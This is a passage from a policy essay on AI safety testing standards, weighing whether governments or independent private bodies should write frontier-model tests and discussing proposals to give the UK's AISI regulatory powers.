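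Countries could instead accept each other's test results. Britain already recognises American and Japanese accounting standards, and the Companies Act obliges the Takeover Panel to cooperate with similar bodies abroad. Foreign governments might accept a private body whose standards work is publicly funded more readily than a government office or a body funded by American companies, but none has yet had to decide.

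### Should government write the standards itself?

If officials wrote the tests, legislatures would not have to worry about delegating power to a private body or about who sat on its board. Officials also answer to elected politicians, have access to secret intelligence and do not need a developer's money. The argument that private bodies have more expertise is weaker for AI than for accounting, because public bodies already do some of the leading work, such as AISI's Zero Energy test.

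The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards for frontier models. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the US government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

The Tony Blair Institute also wants to make AISI independent, but opposes giving it regulatory powers because they would threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body. That reputation depends partly on companies' willingness to share models, and they might share less with a regulator. A legal right of access would solve much of this problem. Fathom objects that fixed rules become outdated. This is a reason to update tests often, which an agency could also do if it had the staff and a fast procedure.

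A better reply is that a private body's standard is harder to weaken secretly under political pressure. An administration that wanted faster AI development could tell its own testers to weaken a standard, and outsiders might never learn of it. If a private body had written the standard, the Secretary would have to amend it in public and defend the change. This protection depends on the body also being independent of developers. Few qualified people have no ties to developers, and a government that could not find enough of them to satisfy part 2 should use its power under part 1 to write the tests itself.
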